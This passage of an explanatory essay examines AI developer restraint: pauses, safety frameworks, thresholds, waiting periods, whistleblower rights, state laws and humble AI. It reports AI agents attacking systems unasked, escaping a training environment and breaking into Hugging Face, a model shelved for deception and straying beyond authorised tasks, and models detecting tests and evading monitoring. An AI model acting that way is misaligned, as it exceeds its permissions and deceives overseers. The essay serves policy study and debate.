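Lists of unbuilt technologies have the opposite bias, because they can include things that nobody badly wanted. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, after a successful engine test. The missile would have spread radiation over friendly countries on its way to the target, but ballistic missiles could already do the job better, so the cancellation may not have been a moral decision. Restraint can also be temporary. Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018, and said in 2025 that one had flown 14,000 kilometres. In other apparent cases of restraint,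 development continues in secret, as it did in the Soviet biological weapons programme.

These examples show that people don't always build what they can, but they don't show how often restraint works, because nobody knows how many tempting technologies there have been in total. In most of Grace's cases, the restraint came from regulators or public opinion, so they are better evidence that governments can stop companies than that rival companies will stop themselves.

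### How the argument changed in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was so simple that if one company refused, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He thought development could still be slowed slightly. By denying authoritarian countries advanced chips, democracies could gain a lead of a few years and use it to build AI more carefully.

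Employees of the AI companies made a bolder request in late July, when more than 1,000 of them signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A column in Deseret News put the number of signatories at 1,376, at least a quarter of them anonymous. The column describes the letter as a call to slow down until humans can control the models, but the passage it quotes says only that society "may need the option to buy time". This is close to the Off Switch idea, which people can support without agreeing to stop now.

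The letter is some evidence of the shared fear that makes mutual restraint possible. Micah Carroll of OpenAI commented that in an international race to the bottom, probably "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also signed, and that the company endorsed the letter.

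By September, Amodei was arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. Now they had models worth studying, he argued, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

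Amodei's plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators embedded in each company would check that it kept its commitments, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. The first step would provide the verification missing from the first table, and the second would bind rivals within the democracies. The plan does much less about China, so Amodei still wants to keep the chip controls.

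Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was running the leading company when he called for a slowdown. A common limit would help preserve its lead. This is a good reason to let someone else set the limit, but a weaker reason to reject one, because the leading company is also the one that can slow down most safely. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had both responded favourably to the essay.

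### Six weeks, or two to three days

Lotz reports that when Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay on 30 November, he said the company would wait longer if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland says the group's model probably slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research. When the training run starts in January, the company can use whatever its researchers have learned in the meantime.

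Limiting research could provide much more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies shift computing power away from making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use the time to set up something more lasting.

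Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. Reacting to a separate promise by Anthropic to wait 14 days before using its new models for research, he compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. The comparison is fair if stopping is possible, but it leaves out Anthropic's competitors, who are Amodei's whole case for not stopping alone.

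### Limits that rivals could share

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents people's control over the future as both the reason to build AI and the reason to limit it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

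Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the terms of the game, OpenAI has described the outcome worth 6 to each player but not what would stop players from abandoning it.

It did suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is closely related to pretraining loss and indicates how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Lower figures are better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit.

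A limit on loss would not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score for general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

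Companies could also cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. An honest company might respond to the limit with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. He would therefore also track what models can do after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. More measures would make cheating harder but give companies more to argue about.

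### The United States and China

An agreement among American companies would not answer Bessent's objection that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The objection assumes that Chinese companies would continue at the same speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, and a slower American industry would give them less to copy. The United States would therefore give up less by slowing down than the first table suggests, though this benefit shrinks as Chinese companies catch up and rely more on their own research.

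The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. After a state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said, according to Voice of America, that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

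A hotline could help each side learn what the other fears and avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side builds. Lifland would have the United States pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Acheson's question about persuading a paranoid adversary "by example" applies here too. But Lifland's plan is safer than unilateral disarmament because the pause would end if China did not respond, and the United States would mainly lose some of its lead, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

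### What one company can achieve alone

If Anthropic's delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only a few days, most of its value must come from how others respond to it. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy good practices, and describes one way to get them to. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but less so for a long delay, because a rival that copied it would give up the chance to move ahead.

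Outside scrutiny is the clearest candidate for a precedent. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and Amodei says that a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The order of events does not prove that the commitment led to the accord's recommendation, but a government can more easily ask for what a leading company already does.

Anyone can say that AI is dangerous, but restraint also makes a company's warnings more believable if it requires a sacrifice, such as giving up six weeks and reassigning 100 skilled people. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a company has sacrificed, though. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone at the company would probably expose a fake pause.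 The embedded evaluators could resolve the question by confirming what Anthropic had planned to do in November and what it did instead.

The best evidence that one company's example can move another is that Anthropic published normally secret figures about its models after OpenAI did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who admitted that publishing the company's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used the figures to show that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years. Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures "in kind". Outsiders learned something important about the pace of AI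 from these disclosures.

Such figures could also frighten a rival into going faster. In the second table, A holds back only if it thinks B is reasonably likely to do the same, and a graph showing that B's progress has sped up sevenfold gives A reason to doubt that B will. Companies that want disclosure to encourage restraint therefore need to reveal what they have given up, such as cancelled training runs, as well as how fast they are moving.

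## Turning restraint into rules for an AI developer

A company's promise to be careful restrains it only if other people can tell when it has broken the promise. Developers therefore need rules, and the arguments for restraint suggest five kinds. Jonas's axiom that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence suggests fixed prohibitions. The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. The value of learning more before an irreversible step supports thresholds and waiting periods. Workers also need a protected right to refuse work or report concerns, because someone with Rotblat's doubts may otherwise have to leave in silence.

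| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | A plan to do the forbidden act | Nobody, once the line exists | The company does not do it, whatever the benefit |
| Burden of proof | A plan to train, use or sell a more capable model | Reviewers who can say no | Work waits until the developer has shown that it is safe enough |
| Threshold | An ability or test result named in advance | Whoever judges the tests | Work stops until the required safeguards are ready |
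| Waiting period | A new and clearly more capable model | The calendar | The company keeps the model out of certain work for a set time |
| Right to refuse or report | A worker's belief that the work is dangerous or breaks the rules | The worker | The worker keeps the job and may tell others |

AI companies have adopted parts of all five, mostly in their safety frameworks. These are published rules that specify which capabilities or test results require particular safeguards or a halt.

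### Fixed prohibitions

A fixed prohibition spares a company from estimating consequences when it most wants a particular answer. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Quartz (2026), the government put the company on a national security blacklist over the refusal. The company kept to its refusal anyway, which is good evidence that it meant it.

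Other prohibitions are harder to define. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow full recursive self-improvement, with models building their successors unaided. But he also says, in a passage Lifland quotes, that AI companies have used models for years to write data-filtering code and to make their chips work more efficiently. A company could technically obey a ban by employing one engineer who approves every change a model proposes but understands none of them.

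The usual way for a company to evade a fixed prohibition is to define the forbidden act so narrowly that its plans fall outside it. The 14-day rule for embryo research was hard to evade this way because an inspector can count days. Amodei's proposal also relies on counting days, since companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve the next one. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a prohibition, but it eventually permits the act.

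### A burden of proof on the developer

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

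The procedure described by 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* is quite demanding. Someone other than the author of the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. OpenAI said it had begun to put these recommendations into practice.

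Separate vetoes protect against a single optimist, but everyone who holds one works for the company. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, doubts that people who have put years into building something can think critically about its dangers. He wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in such decisions. He also wants a wide margin for error. In his view, a serious risk to other people might be justified if the benefits were perhaps ten times the costs, but not if they were only 1.1 times the costs.

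Saunders ranks the evidence a developer might offer, from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes." He puts little trust in a model that its developers patched after it did something dangerous. If they do not understand why it happened, they cannot know how many similar problems remain.

A developer can appear to meet the burden of proof by choosing which evidence to present. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei acknowledges that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

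### Thresholds that halt work

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, came close to requiring an unconditional halt. The company said its system of safety levels required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing safeguards.

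Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, explains the change by citing the race objection. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it promises to delay in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

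- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it does at least as well as they do.

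Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most. Under the policy, Anthropic would only "strongly consider" pausing in that case.

Some critics consider this a broken promise. One participant in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic employees claimed more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the sirens. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely also think it broke its commitments. By Anthropic's own account, the situation that would make a lone pause harmful had not yet arisen when the company released itself from the old policy. The new policy at least makes clear that outsiders should not count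 on a halt, which is better than letting them rely on a promise the company no longer intends to keep.

The rewrite also added checks. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and another senior official normally approve it, but if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from rivals' models, the company's board and a separate trust must approve it too. An executive who argues that "someone else will do it anyway" therefore has to persuade more people.

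OpenAI's thresholds have changed as well. Saunders recalls that the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, did not specify whether the company would release a model at the "Critical" level, where the danger could extend to all of humanity. A senior executive asked him whether he couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to deploy such a model. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment, and OpenAI promised not to release models at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk.

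In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to meet the Critical threshold, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for release. A company can therefore pass the Critical threshold with enough protection, though the name may sound like a fixed limit. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had begun rewriting the framework a few weeks earlier. Changing a rule just as a model reaches its threshold looks suspicious, although the old text dated mostly from 2023 and may have been out of date.

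OpenAI has also added halts that do not require a committee decision. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the affected training run should pause automatically. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and that staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds.

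A developer that doesn't measure what its models can do can evade a threshold without lying. When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, nobody was monitoring it because the company had underestimated what it could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring for its more capable training runs, which uses about 20 per cent more computing power.

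The clearest recent case of a threshold stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision delayed OpenAI much less than it first seemed to, but the company had still chosen not to sell a finished model.

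### Waiting periods

A waiting period applies even when every test looks good. Anthropic is trying one, and will not use a newly trained frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days. Rojas notes that Amodei recommends a legal minimum of more than 60 days. Under Amodei's proposal, a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

Even a two-week wait could matter, because the rule would apply to one model after another. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept following the rule while AI took over more and more research, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it would apply to every small improvement.

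A developer could evade the rule by improving its model in many small steps, so that no single version counts as significantly more capable. It could also spend the two weeks preparing experiments to run on the fifteenth day. A company that used the two weeks to study how the model behaves, and could extend them if it found reason to, would get much more from the rule than one that only waited for them to end.

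### The right to refuse or report

Saunders had planned to leave OpenAI quietly. He then received an agreement, kept secret from current staff, under which departing employees could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. He realised that OpenAI could fire a safety adviser who disagreed with it and then use the agreement to stop that person from warning the government. OpenAI took steps to undo these arrangements only after they became public.

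Anthropic's policy now rules out agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff can report violations anonymously, and to someone other than the official in charge of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation and to tell the board about the reports every quarter. But the policy does not give an engineer the right to decline to work on a training run and keep the job.

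Employees can only report problems they know about, so a company can weaken the right to report by keeping them uninformed. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. The rest get a version with a few passages removed. The company's reasons, that it has grown and that some of the information is very sensitive, are reasonable, but the change means fewer people can notice a problem.

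### Oaths, resignations and reasons to stay

Some people want AI researchers to take an oath, as many doctors do. Oren Etzioni (2018), then head of the Allen Institute for AI, drafted one in *A Hippocratic oath for artificial intelligence practitioners*. Those who take it promise, among other things, not to play God or let their technology do so.

Some evidence suggests that oaths can change what people do. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who then played a tax game for real money. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no significant effect. Those who took the oaths knew exactly what honesty required and had the chance to cheat soon afterwards, whereas a researcher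 who promises not to play God may face the decision years later and will probably have to work out whether the promise applies.

An oath is more useful if it names specific acts and someone can enforce it. Dutch bank employees have had to take one since 2015, and a disciplinary board can fine those who break it or temporarily bar them from banking. AI researchers have no such board, but they could still promise something specific, such as never to sign a safety case they do not believe.

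Resigning is the strongest form of refusal. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* describes a surge of public attention to the danger. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the general case for resigning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

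Saunders's history supports both staying and leaving. He and his colleagues won the commitment on Critical models because they were present when the company discussed it. Many or all of those who had spoken up later left, so OpenAI reached the Critical threshold without them. But he could tell the public about the secret agreements only because he had left, and public pressure helped change those agreements.

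It would therefore help if people decided beforehand what would make them leave. Saunders lists warning signs such as being denied information, watching bad decisions go uncorrected, and seeing no way to hold the leaders to account. He thinks the safest default is then to leave. A researcher could write such conditions down and show them to a friend outside the company. Otherwise it is easy to decide each year that this year's compromise is the last. Rotblat's colleagues found reasons to stay even after the threat that had led them to join was gone.

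### What state laws enforce

Safety frameworks were at first only voluntary commitments. In 2025, TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* noted that Anthropic judged its own compliance and would face no outside penalty for a breach except damage to its reputation. Three American states have since passed laws that change this slightly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law that also starts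 in 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), explains that the Illinois law is the first to require annual independent audits, from 2028.

These duties make it harder to hide an accident, but none of them specifies when a company must stop. The fine is also small, at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says that the company wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promises to delay, remains voluntary.

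President Trump's executive order calls only for voluntary access to models before their release, Quartz reports, whereas Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training runs. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports Amodei's suggestion that Congress could let an existing federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still weak, but he would trust a government more than the companies to make them.

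### One model under all five rules

Suppose a company has just trained a model and wants to sell it next week. In tests, the model showed enough knowledge of biology to replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would need to design a new pathogen. It refused nearly every dangerous request, and the company's classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, caught most of the rest. But in a third of the test records, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. A rival will have a similar model in two months.

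| Rule | Sell it next week? | Use it for AI research next week? |
|---|---|---|
| Never help anyone make a biological weapon | Yes, if the safeguards work | Yes |
| The developer must prove safety | No | No |
| Dangerous biology requires stronger safeguards | Only if they are ready | Only if they are ready |
| Wait 14 days before research use | Yes | No |
| Staff may refuse or report | Yes, but someone may object publicly | Yes, with the same risk |

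The prohibition is weaker than it looks because it forbids an act but not the ability to perform it. A company that promised never to keep a model capable of designing a pathogen would have to retrain or delete this one.

Under the burden of proof, the main question is how reliable the tests are. A model that refuses dangerous requests because it thinks someone is watching may not refuse the same requests from a customer. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, require developers to track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. This problem affects tests of the classifiers less, because they screen the same text whatever the model believes. The worrying finding about biology is not weakened and is more reliable than the reassuring results, since a model can hide an ability but cannot display one it lacks. The company could try to strengthen the evidence by testing the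 model on conversations that look exactly like real use, or by examining its internal workings for signs that it behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched.

What the threshold requires depends on whose framework applies. Under Anthropic's current policy, the company would extend its strongest existing protections to more uses of the model and tell policymakers about the most worrying ways to misuse it. Its two promises to delay would not apply, because both concern models that automate AI research. Even if this model did that too, the company would probably not be far enough ahead for the first promise to apply, since a rival is two months behind. The 2023 policy would have made no exception for the rival.

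The 14-day wait does nothing to reduce biological risks, since the company could sell the model on the first day. A customer could then use it for AI research before the company did. The wait would be more useful if it applied before the company sold the model.

A biologist on the testing team who distrusts the results could write the dissent report, go to the board or refuse to sign the safety case. None of this would stop the sale unless someone with a veto agreed with her.

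Each rule guards against a different mistake, so satisfying one does not excuse breaking another. The company should follow the strictest rule and hold the model back until it has better evidence. The rival will still release its model, but the company can spend the two months warning the government and offering the rival its classifiers.

A developer who weighed only harms and benefits could reach the opposite conclusion. In an invented example, the model brings 10 units of benefit a month but carries a 1 per cent chance per year of a disaster that does 6,000 units of harm, an expected loss of 5 a month. Selling now is worth 60 over a year. If two months of extra work would halve the danger, waiting is worth 75 (ten months at 7.5 each), so without a rival the developer should wait.

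Now add the rival, and suppose its model is just as useful and just as dangerous. Once that model is on sale, the world gets the same benefit and runs the same risk whatever the first company does. The company's decision matters only for the two months before the rival's release, when selling is worth 10 and waiting is worth nothing, so it should sell. If the rival reasons the same way, it will hurry too.

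The model's suspicions affect this calculation only by changing the estimated chance of disaster. If they raise it from 1 to 3 per cent, selling early is worth minus 10 and the company should wait. The answer changes at 2 per cent, and tests that the model may have seen through cannot establish whether the true chance is above or below that figure. The person choosing the estimate also knows which answer the company would prefer. If the developer bears the burden of proof, it cannot settle the question with a favourable guess.

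### Telling restraint from publicity

Companies have commercial reasons to appear restrained. In June 2026 Anthropic called on the major AI laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed a few days earlier to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but a company can have a selfish motive for doing something sensible. It is more useful to ask what the company gave up, whether outsiders can check this, and whether it stated its conditions beforehand.

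Giving up revenue or computing power is a fairly good sign of restraint, because a developer that wanted only publicity could give up less. OpenAI uses computing power for monitoring that it could use to train models, and it lost a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. How much Anthropic loses by delaying training is harder to judge because, as Rojas reports, Amodei expects continuing research to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

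Outsiders can check more than they could a year ago. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The evaluators will be most convincing when they publish something the company would have preferred to leave out.

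Conditions stated in advance are the rarest kind of rule. In February Anthropic set a goal of building a method for finding holes in its chemical and biological safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said how it would measure success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal in October. A condition should look like this, except that Anthropic judged its own success and would not have had to stop anything if it had missed the goal.

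The conditions for halting work are much vaguer. Anthropic will extend its training delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, but has not said what would satisfy it. OpenAI wants the first shared limit to depend on how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but has not set the threshold. Either company could make its restraint far easier to believe by publishing, before it runs a test, which result would make it stop.

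## Building humility into AI systems

Safety frameworks bind the people who build a model. But an AI agent that works alone for hours takes many steps that nobody has approved, so some writers want the model itself to have something like reverence. Woodruff defined reverence as a capacity for certain feelings, and nobody knows whether an AI model feels anything. Developers can more realistically aim for the conduct that reverence is supposed to produce, by building a model that treats its own judgement as fallible and doesn't use all the power it has.

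### Schwitzgebel's humble superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly destroy humanity. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the danger is significant but less certain, partly because developers might be able to make such a system humble, cautious and multilateral. *Humble Superintelligence* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes humility as recognising a real chance that the other side is right, which is possible even for someone who knows more. A professor who could out-argue any undergraduate about Kant can still admit that a student may be right on some point, perhaps by imagining an expert who agrees with the student. A superintelligent AI could likewise imagine another superintelligence that disagreed with it.

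Imagining an opponent gives the AI a reason to doubt itself even when no human can refute it, but only if the imagined opponent is a good one. A professor who is sure of his interpretation will tend to imagine weak opponents. Bringing in real opponents would be safer, and Schwitzgebel also suggests including AI systems with different views in the discussion.

A cautious AI would take a small step, wait to see how people reacted, and reassess. It would often refrain from doing what it thought best if that would be disruptive. Schwitzgebel's reason is close to the unilateralist's curse, in which a single dissenter can act against everyone else's judgement. A multilateral AI would therefore seek the approval of people and other AI systems before acting, without manipulating them to get it.

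Schwitzgebel also argues that greater intelligence would not make humility unnecessary. Edmund Burke, the British critic of the French Revolution, preferred gradual change because nobody can foresee all the effects of sudden change. A superintelligence could foresee more than Burke's contemporaries, but it might share the world with others like itself. To predict what another would do, it might have to work through all of the other's reasoning, which it could not do in time if both were using their full capacity and responding to each other. Jonas's gap between power and foresight could therefore persist however intelligent the machines became. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence with no equals, which is also the kind that would most need restraining.

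Schwitzgebel's other model is Daoism, which he interprets as valuing the patterns of the world, including life and death, for their own sake. A Daoist superintelligence might see people as a nature lover sees wild animals, and let things take their course, even when it is sometimes painful. Jared Harris objected in the comments that this attitude could lead to "preserving natural beauty" against people's wishes, or to steering people without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

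The objection is strong. Park rangers may love elk, but they do not consult them before culling the herd. An AI that admired human life as it is could withhold a treatment for ageing because death is part of that life. Harris preferred the professor's kind of humility, which means taking the other person's side and trying to see how they could be right. An AI with that humility would have to ask people whether they wanted the treatment.

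### Carlsmith on reverence without trust

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a series of essays about how to treat things and beings that we do not control. One of them, *On attunement* (Carlsmith, 2024), is about a "meaning-laden receptivity to the world", which means being open to what the world is like and to finding it meaningful, as well as acting on it.

In an earlier essay in the series, Carlsmith borrows the Chinese terms *yin*, for receiving and letting go, and *yang*, for acting and controlling. Reverence is mostly *yin*, and he thinks part of it survives without God. Everyone is still what the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr called a creature, born through a process they did not control into a world they did not make. Carlsmith also finds something like reverence in people who try to see the world as it is instead of as they wish it were.

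Reverence often brings trust, and Carlsmith thinks trust needs evidence. He mentions Timothy Treadwell, who tried to be gentle with wild bears until one ate him, and wasps whose larvae eat their way out of living caterpillars. Niebuhr sees human beings as creators as well as creatures, and thinks they have to resist evil. Carlsmith also questions the opposite attitude, which he finds in Yudkowsky, of never feeling safe. Constant vigilance is tiring, and a person with enough evidence can sometimes relax.

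In *Loving a world you don't trust*, Carlsmith (2024) says that he relates positively to the world while still facing what is bad in it, and connects this with loyalty, forgiveness and a mother's love. The commenter Wei Dai doubts that such feelings are reliable outside the situations they came from, citing the effort in Chinese history to make people feel towards their ruler what they felt towards their parents.

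Carlsmith writes mainly about human attitudes, but his distinction also applies to relations between people and AI. People can treat a model considerately without giving it control of a power station, and a model could respect people without assuming they are always right.

### What the developers wrote down

Carlsmith later co-led the writing of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to shape the character of its AI model, Claude. The document generally favours good judgement over strict rules, because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. It says Claude should be wary of how power distorts judgement, refuse power it should not have, and respect what it inherits and cannot replace. This is close to reverence in Woodruff's sense, but it involves no claim about feelings.

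Askell and colleagues trust Claude's judgement much less when people want to correct or stop it. Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, even if it is confident in its reasoning and its other values favour doing so. They explain that training is imperfect, so a model may have harmful values or mistaken beliefs. They think a good person in Claude's position would accept this oversight for now. Claude does not have to obey every order, but it may not actively resist being stopped. They have some of the same doubt about themselves and expect that parts of their thinking may later look "deeply wrong".

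On 29 October 2026, OpenAI added a similar requirement to its Model Spec, the public description of how its GPT models should behave. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that no user or developer can override the new principle. GPT must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or replace it, or shut it down, because its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. It must not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, and it should raise any disagreement with a decision through proper channels.

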